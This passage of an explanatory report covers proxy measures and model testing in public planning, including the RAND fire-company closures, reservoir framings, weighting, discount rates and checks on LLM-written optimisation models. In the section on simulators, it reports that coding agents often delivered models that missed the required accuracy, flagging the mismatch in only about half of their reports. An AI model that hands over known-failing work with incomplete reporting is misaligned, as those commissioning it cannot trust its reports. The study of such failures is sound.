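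Planners now report **expected unserved energy** alongside the count. Australia's national electricity market sets its reliability standard in these terms, at no more than 0.002% of demand. P would meet that standard with 0.0001%, while Q would reach five times the limit. Expected unserved energy is still an average, so 20,000 MWh lost on one day in ten years counts the same as 2,000 MWh lost every year. Texas, which had a disaster of the first kind in February 2021, adopted a three-part standard in 2024. It keeps the limit of one event in ten years and adds limits on how long an outage may last (under 12 hours) and how much demand it may cut off at once. Duration alone would make Q fail. None of these measures records where an outage occurs, so the valley would need its own figure.

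### Response time and New York's fire companies

The best-known dispute over a proxy in public planning concerns fire engines. Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the number of firefighters and engines hardly changed. The city brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had worked mostly for the military, and together they set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Its fire project ran from 1968 to 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the project from the inside, since Peter Kolesar was a member of the team, and calls response time "the key proxy" for the fire department's performance.

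Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who campaigned against the station closures that followed, give the fullest account of how the models chose them. As Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, explain it, one model estimated the average response time in a district from a simple formula:

T = k × √(A / (N − b))

A is the district's area, N is the number of fire companies based there, b is the number of those companies that are busy, and k is a constant that depends on speed. The analysts sorted the city into seven classes of fire hazard and aimed for equal response times within each class. Districts with faster response times than their class average lost companies. From 1975, a second model picked the individual company whose removal would leave the lowest average travel time.

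Two invented districts show what this rule does. Both cover 9 square kilometres, are in the same hazard class and have k = 2. The crowded district has 12 companies because it has many fires, and 3 are busy on average, so T is 2.0 minutes. The quiet one has 5 companies with 1 busy on average, so T is 3.0 minutes. Equalising takes companies from the crowded district. If it loses three, its average rises to only 2.4 minutes, which still looks better than the quiet district's. But most of the damage happens on bad nights, which the average doesn't reflect. On a night with 7 companies busy, the crowded district's response time would be 2.7 minutes before the cut and 4.2 minutes after it.

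New York City made its first closures in November 1972, disbanding six of its 375 fire companies and moving seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. By 1975 it had cut 35 companies. The Wallaces found that most of these came from areas with many fires (cited in Fire Engineering, 2012).

The Wallaces' main objection is that the analysts never tied response time to deaths, injuries or fire damage. The analysts also measured time only until a unit reached the alarm box, although getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in an overcrowded tenement. The Wallaces also criticise RAND's timing data, which covered about 2,000 trips by 15 units. Eleven of those units were in Lower Manhattan, and none was an engine.

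The modellers reject this picture of careless work. Green and Kolesar write that the team spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records, built a detailed simulation of firefighting before relying on any simple formula, and measured travel speeds despite the union's resistance. Other cities have since confirmed the travel-time model. Green and Kolesar also report savings of $5 million a year on a budget of $375 million. In the journal *Management Science* in 1980, the Wallaces questioned the modellers' professional responsibility and competence in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*. The modellers complained in their *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were using an unrelated paper as an occasion to repeat old allegations.

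In much of this exchange, the two sides are discussing different things. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) states that the team had validated the model in New York and that recent changes to fire companies drew partly on it. The Wallaces call the models unvalidated. Both can be right, since a formula can predict travel times well even if nobody knows how much damage an extra minute causes. The modellers knew about this gap. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) lists the use of internal measures as proxies for "global ones" among the issues it treats. The Wallaces also describe an undated memo from about 1972 in which Edward Ignall proposed to relate property damage to response distance, to estimate the harm done by an extra minute.

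The Wallaces also claim that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires and abandonment that destroyed much of the South Bronx, and that officials wanted poor neighbourhoods to shrink. These claims are harder to establish. Alarms had nearly doubled before the first closure, and by the Wallaces' account fires and abandonment were already spreading from block to block by 1969. Having fewer fire companies could well have made the spread worse, but comparing dates and places cannot separate that effect from the effects of everything else happening there. The objection to the proxy does not depend on the officials' motives.

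### Limits and trade-offs

Once the analysts have settled the measures, they decide which can be traded off against one another and which become limits. A limit suits a legal duty or a physical danger. Its drawback is that no gain on other measures can make up for missing it by even one unit, while doing better than it requires counts for nothing.

Planners can calculate the price implied by a limit. The energy agency could have dropped its penalty on unserved energy and required instead that no district go short by more than 600 MWh a year. This would rule out Plan A, which leaves the valley nearly 2,000 MWh short, and make Plan B the best option. Adopting the limit means being willing to pay at least €16,700 per MWh, the value of V at which Plan B overtakes Plan A. Solvers for linear models report a similar figure, the shadow price, which is how much the total cost would fall if a limit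 were one unit looser. A board that sees the shadow price can ask whether it would defend that price in public.

### Rival framings on the Red River

Careful consultation does not guarantee a good formula. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) tested this on four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which generate electricity, irrigate farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Keeping the water high behind the dams helps generate electricity but leaves less room to catch a flood.

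The researchers framed the same aims in four ways and ran a separate search on each framing. Each search produced a set of operating rules, none of which could be improved on one aim without harming another. They then re-tested all the rules on a hundred times as many simulated river flows and also scored each set on the measures from the other three framings.

| Framing | What the search tried to improve | Result in the re-test |
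|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The worst 20-year average for power, water shortage and flood damage, over 50 simulated runs | Good for power, but several rules let a 100-year flood overtop Hanoi's dikes |
| Worst 1% | The worst 1 year in 100 for each aim, with the flood peak kept below the dikes | Flood protection held, with less power |
| Average year | Average power, shortage and time above the first flood alarm, with the same flood-peak measure and limit as above | More power, but flood peaks were higher than the search had predicted |
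| Average year plus steadiness | The same, plus little variation in power from year to year | At its steadiest, much worse average power and water supply |

Vietnamese agencies had helped to shape the worst-case framing, which sounds like the most cautious one. The agriculture ministry wanted conservative rules, and the national committee for flood and storm control had suggested the damage formula, in which the penalty climbs very steeply once the river passes 11.25 metres. (The dikes are 13.4 metres high.) But the framing averaged damage over 20 years, and one catastrophic flood among nineteen quiet years can score about the same as many small floods, so the scoring did little to steer the search away from catastrophe. The resulting rules kept the big reservoirs full to generate electricity and relied on a small one to catch the floods. A stakeholder who chose a sensible-looking compromise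 from these rules would have chosen badly without knowing it.

The worst-1% framing used the height of the flood peak instead of estimated damage, and still kept damage low. It had another drawback besides the lost power, because the rules that best prevented extreme peaks kept the river moderately high for longer, which puts sustained pressure on the dikes.

Water supply was less sensitive than flooding, but the choice of measure still mattered. All four framings squared each day's shortage, so one day short by 10 units counted as much as a hundred days short by 1. The search therefore favored many small shortages over a few large ones, a pattern the ministry had accepted in 2013. The supply losses appeared when the researchers asked for steady electricity, because the rules with the steadiest output made average shortages much worse.

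These simulations assume a stable climate and do not show what would have happened in Hanoi. The three added framings also took 1.7 million hours of computing time, compared with 400,000 for the worst case alone. A smaller team can still re-score a finished plan on measures that the search did not use, which takes far less computing than a new search and would have exposed the flood problem. Other water researchers have taken up the idea with fewer framings. *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) compares two, one of which puts minimum flows for the river's ecology ahead of water users' demand.

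### Three ways to set weights

Aims that are not limits have to be weighed against each other. The river authority's four flood schemes, for example, combine avoided damage and protected households differently. Scheme A avoids £50m of damage and protects 400 households, B avoids £42m and protects 1,500, C avoids £30m and protects 1,800, and D avoids £52m and protects 100.

**Multi-criteria decision analysis** scores every option on every aim, usually from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. With equal weights on damage and households, B scores 0.68 and A 0.54. The main objection is that the weights have no fixed meaning, because the scale depends on which options are listed. If C and D are removed, A and B tie under the same equal weights, although neither scheme has changed. Equal weights imply a price of about £12,900 per household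 when all four schemes are listed, but about £7,300 when only A and B are.

Practitioners reply that it is a mistake to ask how important an aim is in general. In swing weighting, they ask instead what it is worth to move from the worst option to the best on each aim (£22m of damage against 1,700 households, for instance), and they ask again whenever the list of options changes. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't settle whose answers to use. A workshop of ten officials can produce consistent weights that the public would reject.

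Dutch researchers developed **participatory value evaluation**, in which large numbers of residents see the public budget, the available projects and their effects, and each choose a package that the budget can cover. Analysts then look for the weights that best explain everyone's choices. Some design tools learn preferences in a similar way from the designs people pick. Because participants spend public money rather than their own, a poor household's answer counts as much as a rich one's, unlike in methods based on what people would pay. About 30,000 people took part in a Dutch exercise in 2020 on which COVID restrictions to lift first.

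People who volunteer for such an exercise may differ from those who don't, so the organisers can repeat it with a representative panel and compare the results. But a panel does not correct for effects that the organisers didn't show participants. If thousands of residents saw only the avoided damage, they would choose scheme D, and the estimated weights would look very precise despite omitting the other effects.

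The last approach sets no weights in advance. Analysts keep the aims separate and draw a **trade-off curve**, which shows the best possible result on one aim for each level of another. Quinn and colleagues chose this approach because a single combined score can let one aim dominate unexpectedly, especially when the money values are uncertain. They recommend using economic estimates afterwards to help people choose among the plans. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues for this approach for lake operators, who have to balance the interests of farmers downstream against those of residents on the shore and need to see what each compromise would sacrifice.

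The curve does not rule out any of the four flood schemes, since each beats every other on one of the two aims. But the gaps between neighbouring schemes on the curve give the range of prices at which B is the best choice, about £7,300 to £40,000 per household. Members who could never agree on an exact price may easily agree that it lies in that range, which is enough to choose B. For a decision with two or three main aims, the curve is therefore a better starting point than a survey or a weighting exercise, which can come afterwards if the board is still divided. With five aims and a hundred plans, however, a board may simply pick the plan its staff recommend.

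### The discount rate

Plans that last for decades also need to weight benefits by when they arrive. The discount rate that sets this weight is often in a technical appendix, where it is easy to miss. A rate of r multiplies a benefit that arrives in t years by 1/(1 + r)^t. Suppose the river authority can afford either to repair its walls, which avoids £20m of damage in year 10, or to widen the river, which avoids £50m in year 50.

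| Discount rate | Repair the walls | Widen the river |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | £14.2m | £9.0m |
| 1.5% | £17.2m | £23.8m |

The choice flips at about 2.3%, although no fact about the river has changed.

Economists often build the rate from three parts:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth in income per person, and η describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, reduces the weight on later wellbeing simply because it is later. Suppose two analysts agree on growth of 1% and an η of 1.5 but disagree about δ. One sets δ at zero and gets 1.5%, while the other sets it at 2% and gets 3.5%. With δ at 2%, the wellbeing of a person fifty years from now counts for about 37% of the same wellbeing today. Analysts cannot settle the choice of δ by forecasting, so the authority's members should make it knowingly.

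A serious argument for higher discount rates is that if public money could earn 3.5% elsewhere, investing it would leave later residents richer than widening the river would. But they gain only if somebody invests the money and keeps it for them, which a river authority can rarely do. An authority that can't should at least run the search at two rates and show the board both plans.

### A record of what was left out

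Some effects will stay out of the formula because nobody can measure them in time, or because they would make the model too slow. The analysts should write these down while they still remember the reasons. For the energy agency, three entries might look like this:

| Left out | Why | Who may lose | What to check before adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where outages fall | The model adds up unserved energy for the whole region | Valley residents | Unserved energy by district |
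| Outages longer than a day | The sample of weather years is too short | People who depend on medical equipment at home | The plan's performance in the worst winter on record |
| Effects of new lines on the landscape | No agreed measure | Residents along the route | A public hearing on the route |

The last column matters most because it gives a reviewer something to ask for when the recommendation arrives. The list is of little use if it stays inside the team. Ignall's memo on the value of a minute, for example, went to ten people at RAND and the fire department, with copies to seven more, and the closures went ahead.

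## Testing the score, the simulator and the model code

Some faults in a planning tool appear only when a team runs it on a case where they already know roughly what should happen. Most of these runs take little effort, and the team can do them before anyone reads a recommendation. The score, the simulator that predicts what each plan would do, and the code that defines the problem for the solver all need testing.

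### Scoring inaction and known-bad plans

The simplest plan to score is to do nothing. Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *GCAM-Gym*, present a test bed for climate policy search in which doing nothing scores surprisingly well. The test bed connects search programs to GCAM, an integrated assessment model. A program sets a worldwide carbon price for each of seven five-year periods between 2025 and 2060, from zero up to $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide. GCAM works out the consequences, and each period receives a score:

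r = 0.40 × climate + 0.30 × cost + 0.15 × equity + 0.15 × stability

All four parts are penalties, so the best possible value of each is zero:

- **Climate** is −(T − 1.5)² when the temperature reading T is above 1.5°C, and zero otherwise.
- **Cost** is −10 × C, where C is carbon-tax revenue divided by economic output.
- **Equity** is −G, where G is the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of emissions per person across five world regions.
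- **Stability** is −5 times any rise in the electricity price beyond 5% in a period.

A policy's total score is the sum over the seven periods, with no discounting.

C uses tax revenue as a proxy for the cost of climate policy. Revenue is the price multiplied by the emissions that remain, so a price of zero raises nothing and inaction incurs no cost penalty. The proxy also fails when prices are high. Suppose world output is $100 trillion. A price of $100 a tonne on 10 billion tonnes of emissions raises $1 trillion, or 1% of output, and so does a price of $1,000 a tonne on 1 billion tonnes, although the second policy has forced far more expensive cuts. If emissions fell to zero, the cost penalty would again be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that C measures revenue and not lost consumption or welfare, and their software reports each part of the score separately so that users can see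 how it contributes to the total.

They ran seven search methods ten times each. The table gives the results for the setting that considered both the 2°C target and cost. The score is the average of the middle half of the ten runs, counting only each run's best policy.

| Method | Policies tried per run | Best score | 95% interval | Runs that found a policy under 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, which samples new policies around the best earlier ones | 24 | −0.708 | −0.741 to −0.667 | 10 of 10 |
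| Bayesian optimisation started by a language model | 24 | −0.847 | −0.881 to −0.818 | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning, which left the price at zero | 5 | −0.850 | No variation | 0 of 10 |
| Bayesian optimisation (GP-BO), which predicts scores from earlier trials | 24 | −0.900 | −0.948 to −0.849 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | 24 | −0.918 | −0.945 to −0.848 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model choosing prices step by step | 3 | −1.045 | −1.162 to −0.978 | 6 of 10 |
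| Three fixed price schedules | 3 | −1.229 | No variation | 0 of 10 |

The reinforcement learning controller did nothing and missed the 2°C target in every run, yet it scored higher than GP-BO, which met the target in every run. The gap is too small to show that inaction scores better, because GP-BO's interval just includes the controller's score of −0.850. But an official who saw only the two scores would have no reason to prefer the method that met the target. The language model met the target in six runs and scored clearly worse than inaction.

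The weights help to explain this. A carbon tax that raises 1% of output in every period loses 0.21 points over the seven periods. Lowering the 2060 temperature from 2.26°C, the result under the zero price, to 2°C gains only about 0.13 points in that period, plus any gains in earlier periods. The score has no separate term for the 2°C target.

The score isn't useless, since CMA-ES clearly beat inaction and met the target. A team that had used only the other methods, however, might have concluded that a zero carbon price was about as good as anything. (The reinforcement learning controller had trained on a simplified stand-in for GCAM, so its choice does not show that this score drives controllers to inaction. Its runs are useful because they record what inaction scores.)

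A planning team can run the same check on its own formula. The invented energy agency's formula, C = B + R + V × U, passes. If the agency built and ran nothing, B and R would be zero, but all demand would go unserved. With demand of 10 million MWh a year and V at €10,000 per MWh, the penalty would be €100 billion, a hundred times the score of Plan A. Without the V × U term, the plan to build and run nothing would score zero and rank first.

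The team can then score plans that everyone agrees are bad, such as the river authority's scheme D, which protects a business park and few homes but came first on avoided damage. Comparing two similar plans can be even more informative. The energy agency could compare Plan A with a version that costs the same but spreads the same 2,000 MWh shortfall over the whole region instead of one valley. The two scores will be identical, so anyone who thinks the second version is fairer has found an item missing from the formula.

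Inaction is sometimes the best option, for example when a flood wall would cost more than the damage it prevents. The team should then be able to defend the result without referring to the formula. In GCAM-Gym, inaction scores well partly because it imposes no tax, but avoiding a tax does not by itself justify leaving emissions alone.

An earlier experiment suggests one remedy. In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks in a very small integrated assessment model with three quantities: excess carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. At each step, a network could make renewables cheaper, slow economic growth, do both or do neither. One score rewarded distance from limits such as a maximum amount of carbon. Another cut that reward by half if the network used one policy and by three quarters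 if it used both, to represent the cost of intervening. A third gave a point for reaching a sustainable end state and took one away for crossing a limit.

Under the score with policy costs, the networks did nothing as often as they could, but only later on. Over the first 50 steps, their mix of actions was the same under all three scores, and every step included at least one policy. Crossing a limit ended the run and all further reward, so doing nothing early would have lost them much of the possible reward. GCAM-Gym has no such limit, and a run with a zero carbon price continues to 2060 while losing points for warming. Making 2°C in 2060 a constraint would have excluded that run. The choice of score still mattered in the small model. The networks reached the sustainable state most consistently with the first score, though from some starting points they seemed bound to fail under all three.

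### Testing the simulator on the plans the search prefers

A good score is of little use if the simulator supplies wrong numbers. In the simulator, one of GP-BO's policies produced a 2060 temperature of −0.6625°C, with carbon dioxide at 113.7 parts per million. The air held about 180 parts per million during the coldest part of the last ice age, so no carbon price could have achieved this in 35 years.

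Zhang and colleagues reran the policy, leaving out only a routine that should have just checked how well GCAM's equations balanced but also altered the state of the simulation. The rerun gave 1.964°C and 467.5 parts per million. The policy meets the 2°C target on both readings, but its climate penalty for 2060 goes from zero to about 0.09 points.

The size of the error depended on the policy. With a zero carbon price, leaving out the routine raised the 2060 temperature by only 0.035°C, from 2.256°C to 2.291°C. A team that tested the simulator on business as usual would probably have dismissed this difference, but the error for GP-BO's policy was 75 times larger. A search makes such errors more likely to matter because a fault that lowers the temperature raises the score. The top-scoring plans are therefore the ones to rerun and inspect.

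Several cheap checks would have raised the alarm earlier:

- **Ranges.** GCAM-Gym's own specification set ranges for its outputs, including 0 to 10°C for temperature and 300 to 1,500 parts per million for carbon dioxide. Of 2,493 completed runs, 57 went outside the specified ranges, and the software still recorded them as successes.
- **Missing data.** When the figure for economic output was missing, the software set the policy's cost to zero. It could also replace a missing temperature with the previous year's. A tester can find such defaults by deleting an input on purpose and checking that the run stops.
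- **Order.** The one fixed schedule that ran to completion charged for carbon in at least six of the seven periods, yet it ended at 2.415°C, hotter than no carbon price at all. This could be genuine, because burning less coal also removes sulphur pollution that cools the planet. It could also be a fault, so someone should find out before using the results.

Zhang and colleagues do not present the version without the faulty routine as a repaired simulator, and they state that they have not resolved how the faults affect the ranking of the methods. To resolve this, they would have to rerun the searches on a sound simulator. Correcting the winners' scores would not be enough, because each adaptive search used earlier scores, some of them possibly wrong, to decide what to try next. They have also not established the reference period for the temperature readings, so "2°C" here may not mean 2°C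 above pre-industrial levels. The comparison between inaction and GP-BO is therefore provisional too. The fault in the cost proxy is not in doubt, since it follows from the formula.

A simulator can also fit the measurements closely and still be wrong. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked coding agents based on sixteen language models to build simulators of physical devices from a description and some measurements. One agent's model of a battery-driven motor fitted the data almost to the limit of the sensor noise. It also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. But in one experiment, the simulated motor drew 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The agent had fitted two separate values for a single physical constant.

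Comparing the energy going in with the energy coming out exposed the error at once, which more measurements of the same kind would not have done. Planning simulators have similar balances. The water that enters a reservoir must equal the water that leaves it plus the change in storage, and electricity generated must equal the total used, stored and lost.

Most of the failures that Frochte and Schmidt found were easier to spot. In 46 runs on simulated devices, the agent delivered a usable model file that missed the required accuracy. In 40 of those runs, the model missed it even on the data the agent had used for fitting. The agents mentioned the mismatch in about half of their reports but delivered the models anyway. Lack of ability does not explain this, since each of these runs used a language model that had reached the noise limit on another task. Two of the sixteen set-ups, using Opus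 5 and gpt-5.6-sol, solved all four simulated tasks every time.

The original task specified the noise level but not how close the results had to be. When Frochte and Schmidt stated a threshold in a follow-up, the agents compared their results with it and more of the models passed. A public body that orders a simulator from an agent should put the threshold in the brief and do its own check on delivery.

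### Common errors in machine-written models

When a language model writes an optimisation model from a brief, researchers usually check it by comparing its answer with a known one. A planning team has no known answer, and a wrong model can produce the right answer by luck.

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted the possible errors into 83 types in four families. Optimisation specialists then labelled 6,292 models written by thirteen language models.

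| Family | Example | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | A plan can use 2.5 buses because the model treats a whole number as continuous | 1,126 |
| Implementation | The mathematical formulation includes a constraint, but the code leaves it out | 675 |
| Constraints | "Exactly two" in the brief becomes "at most two" | 571 |
| Objective | A wrong sign reverses the goal | 92 |

For some of the language models, up to 31.1% of the formulations with the right answer still contained an error. Errors in the objective were the rarest, but the specialists were checking whether each model followed its brief, so the count doesn't measure how often a brief itself states the wrong goal.

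### Changing a number and solving again

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed tests that do not require a known correct answer. Every number in a brief has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and that role determines, under optimisation theory, how a correct model must respond when the number changes. The tester changes a number, solves the model again and checks whether the response follows that rule. A model that breaks the rule does not match the roles in the brief, even if its original answer was right.

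Suppose a town needs 500 MW of power for one hour. A coal plant can supply up to 300 MW at €40 per MWh, and a gas plant can supply up to 600 MW at €70 per MWh. The cheapest plan takes 300 MW from coal and 200 MW from gas, and costs €26,000. The table compares a correct model with one that leaves out the gas plant's capacity limit and one that sets the gas price ten times too high. Figures that break the rule are in bold.

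| Change | Rule | Correct model | Gas limit missing | Gas price × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | €26,000 | €26,000 | €152,000 |
| Raise coal capacity to 400 MW | Cost must not rise | €23,000 | €23,000 | €86,000 |
| Cut demand to zero | Cost must be zero | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Raise the coal price to €1 million | Cost must equal the cost with the coal plant switched off | €35,000 | €35,000 | €350,000 |
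| Raise demand to 10,000 MW | There must be no feasible plan | No plan | **€691,000** | No plan |
| Swap all the figures for the two plants | Cost must stay the same | €26,000 | **€20,000** | **€35,000** |

The missing gas limit does not affect the original answer, because the town needs only 200 MW from a gas plant that can supply 600 MW. Raising demand to 10,000 MW exposes the error. The two plants can supply only 900 MW together, so a correct model has no solution, while the faulty one has the gas plant supplying 9,700 MW.

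Every test except the swap misses the wrong gas price, because the model still responds in the right direction when any single number changes. The swap catches the error because both plants do the same job, so exchanging their costs and capacities should only exchange their outputs. The energy agency's penalty V has no counterpart to swap with, so these tests would normally miss a V entered in the wrong units, and somebody would have to check the units by hand.

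Li and Hai first ran their tests on 326 correct models of short, textbook-style problems and got no false alarms. An older kind of test wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same models. It cuts a capacity to almost nothing and reports a missing constraint if the best score changes by less than 5%, so it can fail when a resource is plentiful or unused. For example, if a third plant were too expensive to run, cutting its capacity would not change the cost, even though the model contained the plant's capacity limit.

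They then planted single errors in the correct models. The results depend on whether the tester has a reference list of the constraints the model should contain.

| Planted error | Detected with a reference list | Detected without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise instead of minimise, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
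| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits exchanged | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first five rows are the core errors, and with a reference list the tests caught 56.1% of them overall. Li and Hai class eight types of error as detectable, including these five. About 24% of the faulty models across those eight types still gave the right answer to the original problem. The tests caught 40.4% of these models, while comparing answers would have caught none.

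Two of the blind spots matter little. Doubling the whole objective doesn't change which plan ranks first, and a redundant constraint excludes nothing in the cases tested, though it might in untested conditions. The missing constraint is serious. Without a reference list, a model that lacks the gas limit looks like a correct model of a town whose gas plant has no limit, so the tester can't tell that 10,000 MW should be impossible. Someone therefore has to write down the limits separately from the model, which in the two-plant case means adding 300 and 600.

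Li and Hai's longer example shows how such an omission can go undetected. A bakery chain must choose which of three depots to open, and the cheapest correct plan costs $2,760 a week. Li and Hai deleted the rule that crates can leave the Brook depot only if it is open. The cost fell by $610, exactly Brook's operating cost, to $2,150, and the tests flagged nothing. Comparing the cost with the known optimum reveals the error, but a planning team would not know the optimum. A person who read the plan could notice deliveries from a closed depot.

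The results were weaker when a language model also read the brief and assigned the roles. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 562 formulations whose answers matched the published ones, and the tests flagged 155 of them. A language model first reviewed the 155 cases, and people then checked every suspected violation, the uncertain cases and a sample of the rest. Five of the flags (3.2%) identified a genuine violation, and another 31 (20.0%) were on formulations with some other defect. The remaining 76.8% came from misread roles, such as a rate per unit that the language model had labelled as a total requirement. The absence of false alarms on the 326 correct models therefore depends on having the right roles.

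Skipping any test where a number's assigned role conflicts with its use in the formulation reduced the flags from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong formulations caught from 27.6% to 15.9%. A public planning model has far fewer numbers to label than a benchmark of hundreds of problems, so having an analyst check the roles by hand would probably be better.

A full set of tests took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per benchmark model. A national capacity expansion model can take hours to solve, so a team would have to run most of the tests on a small version with a few regions and a few days of data. That would check the equations but not all the input data.

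### Checking with a second language model

Another approach is to ask a second language model to read the first one's work. OptArgus, the system that Li and colleagues built, divides the job between agents that specialise in the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. A coordinating agent chooses which of them to consult. On 484 correct models, the system reported no error in 85.3% of cases, compared with 48.3% for a single agent that checked everything. About one correct model in seven therefore still drew a false alarm. On the 6,292 real outputs, it raised the F1 score from 0.521 to 0.617. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

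*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to translate the finished model back into a description of its parts and another to compare this with the structure the brief calls for. Two more agents explain the solution in ordinary language and look for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. A final agent uses the comments to repair the model. When GPT-4o-mini was used throughout, the share of industrial problems solved correctly rose from 24% to 45%, but only to 29% without the comparison of structures.

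That is a large gain, but more than half of the industrial problems still came out wrong. Liu and colleagues also tested the checkers themselves, on 30 correct models and 270 that they had damaged on purpose, and report precision of 83% to 93%. A checker that rejected every one of these models would be right 90% of the time, so the figures give little idea of how often the system would reject sound work.

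Li and Hai compared the two approaches on 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones. Their tests caught 47.7% of the faulty models and flagged none of the correct ones. A majority vote over five readings by DeepSeek-V4-flash, a stronger language model, caught 93.2% of the faulty models and flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. Most of these false alarms came from flagging a quantity for not being restricted to whole numbers when the reference model did not require it.

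Leaving aside the doubled objectives and redundant constraints, the two approaches together caught 106 of 108 faulty models. The language model had missed only one of those 106, so the falsification tests added very little to the number of errors found. They are still worth running because each flag shows which number changed and which rule the model broke, and an analyst can repeat the test in seconds. Someone has to judge whether each of a language model's objections is right, which becomes a burden when there are many. In a single reading of the formulations Qwen had written, DeepSeek objected to 35.6% of those with correct answers. A sensible order is to fix whatever the tests prove wrong and then read the language model's objections to the rest.

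### A limit missing from the brief

Suppose air-quality rules limit the town's coal plant to 200 MW, but the person who wrote the brief did not know this. The cheapest lawful plan takes 200 MW from coal and 300 MW from gas, and costs €29,000. The correct model in the table still returns the €26,000 plan, with coal at 300 MW, and passes every test. The test rules come from the brief, so they omit the limit, as would any list of constraints an analyst copied from it. Verification cannot replace validation, because it can succeed even when the plan is illegal.

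A language model might do slightly better here. Opt-Verifier checks for a problem type's usual constraints even when the brief omits them, so it might flag that a pollution limit may be missing. It could not work out the 200 MW figure from the brief. The town's pollution officer would know the figure, and could spot the gap by reading a one-page list of the limits in the model. Once the limit is in the brief, the analysts can test it like any other. If they set it to zero, the coal plant must stop and the cost must rise to €35,000.

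## Generating alternatives that cost almost the same

A solver normally returns one plan. For the invented energy region it returned Plan A, at €1,000 million a year, although the model put the cost of Plan B, which adds a second line to the mountain valley, only €10 million higher. Nobody can forecast the cost of a 2035 power system to within 1%, so the two plans were effectively tied. The board would learn of Plan B only if an analyst thought to ask for it, and this can happen even when the model passes every test in the last section.

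**Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA)** is a family of methods that search for plans that cost almost the same. E. D. Brill set out the idea in 1979 for public-sector planning, where people often disagree about goals that are fixed in an optimisation model. In *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition*, Finke, Esser and colleagues (2025) credit Joseph DeCarolis with introducing MGA to energy modelling in 2011.

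The procedure has three steps:

1. Solve the model in the ordinary way to find the minimum cost, C*.
2. Turn cost into a constraint: cost ≤ (1 + s) × C*. The **slack**, s, is the extra share of cost that the planners allow, so 0.1 means 10%.
3. Give the solver a new objective, such as building as little wind power as possible, and solve again. Repeat with other objectives.

All the original constraints still apply, so every alternative meets demand and stays within the emissions cap. A plan that meets these constraints and the cost limit is called a **near-optimal plan**. Planning software now includes these steps. PyPSA's *Modelling to Generate Alternatives*, part of the manual for an open-source energy model, shows how to minimise wind capacity while staying within 5% of the least cost.

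### Three technologies and 10% slack

Suppose a coastal region needs 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of clean electricity a year. Onshore wind costs €50 per MWh and can supply up to 8 TWh. Solar costs €55 and offshore wind €70, and each can supply up to 6 TWh. For simplicity, these prices include any storage. The cheapest plan costs €510 million, so with 10% slack, a plan can cost up to €561 million.

| Objective of the search | Onshore wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Offshore wind (TWh) | Cost (€m) | Above minimum |
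|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | 8 | 2 | 0 | 510 | 0% |
| Most solar | 4 | 6 | 0 | 530 | 3.9% |
| Least solar | 8 | 0 | 2 | 540 | 5.9% |
| Most offshore wind | 6.95 | 0 | 3.05 | 561 | 10% |
| Least onshore wind | 2.45 | 6 | 1.55 | 561 | 10% |

Offshore wind can supply almost a third of demand within the limit, but anyone who saw only the first row might conclude that it has no place in the region. Onshore wind appears in every near-optimal plan, which makes it what researchers call a "must-have", while solar and offshore wind are "real choices".

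The formula ignores whether villagers dislike living near turbines, but the table shows what building fewer would cost. The region can halve its onshore wind for €20 million a year, because solar costs only slightly more. Removing a further 1.55 TWh costs another €31 million, because solar has reached its limit and offshore wind has to fill the gap. A board can discuss those two figures without agreeing on a value for the landscape.

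Some searches have more than one answer. For example, any plan with no solar and between 2 and 3.05 TWh of offshore wind is an answer to the search for the least solar. The most expensive of these plans costs €21 million more than the one in the table. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) adapted their search to avoid such needlessly expensive plans in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*.

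With three technologies, an analyst can increase and decrease each one in turn. Larger models need a rule for what to try next. The classic rule, Hop, Skip and Jump, penalises whatever earlier plans used. In a simple version, each technology gets one penalty point for every plan it has appeared in, and the solver minimises total output weighted by these points.

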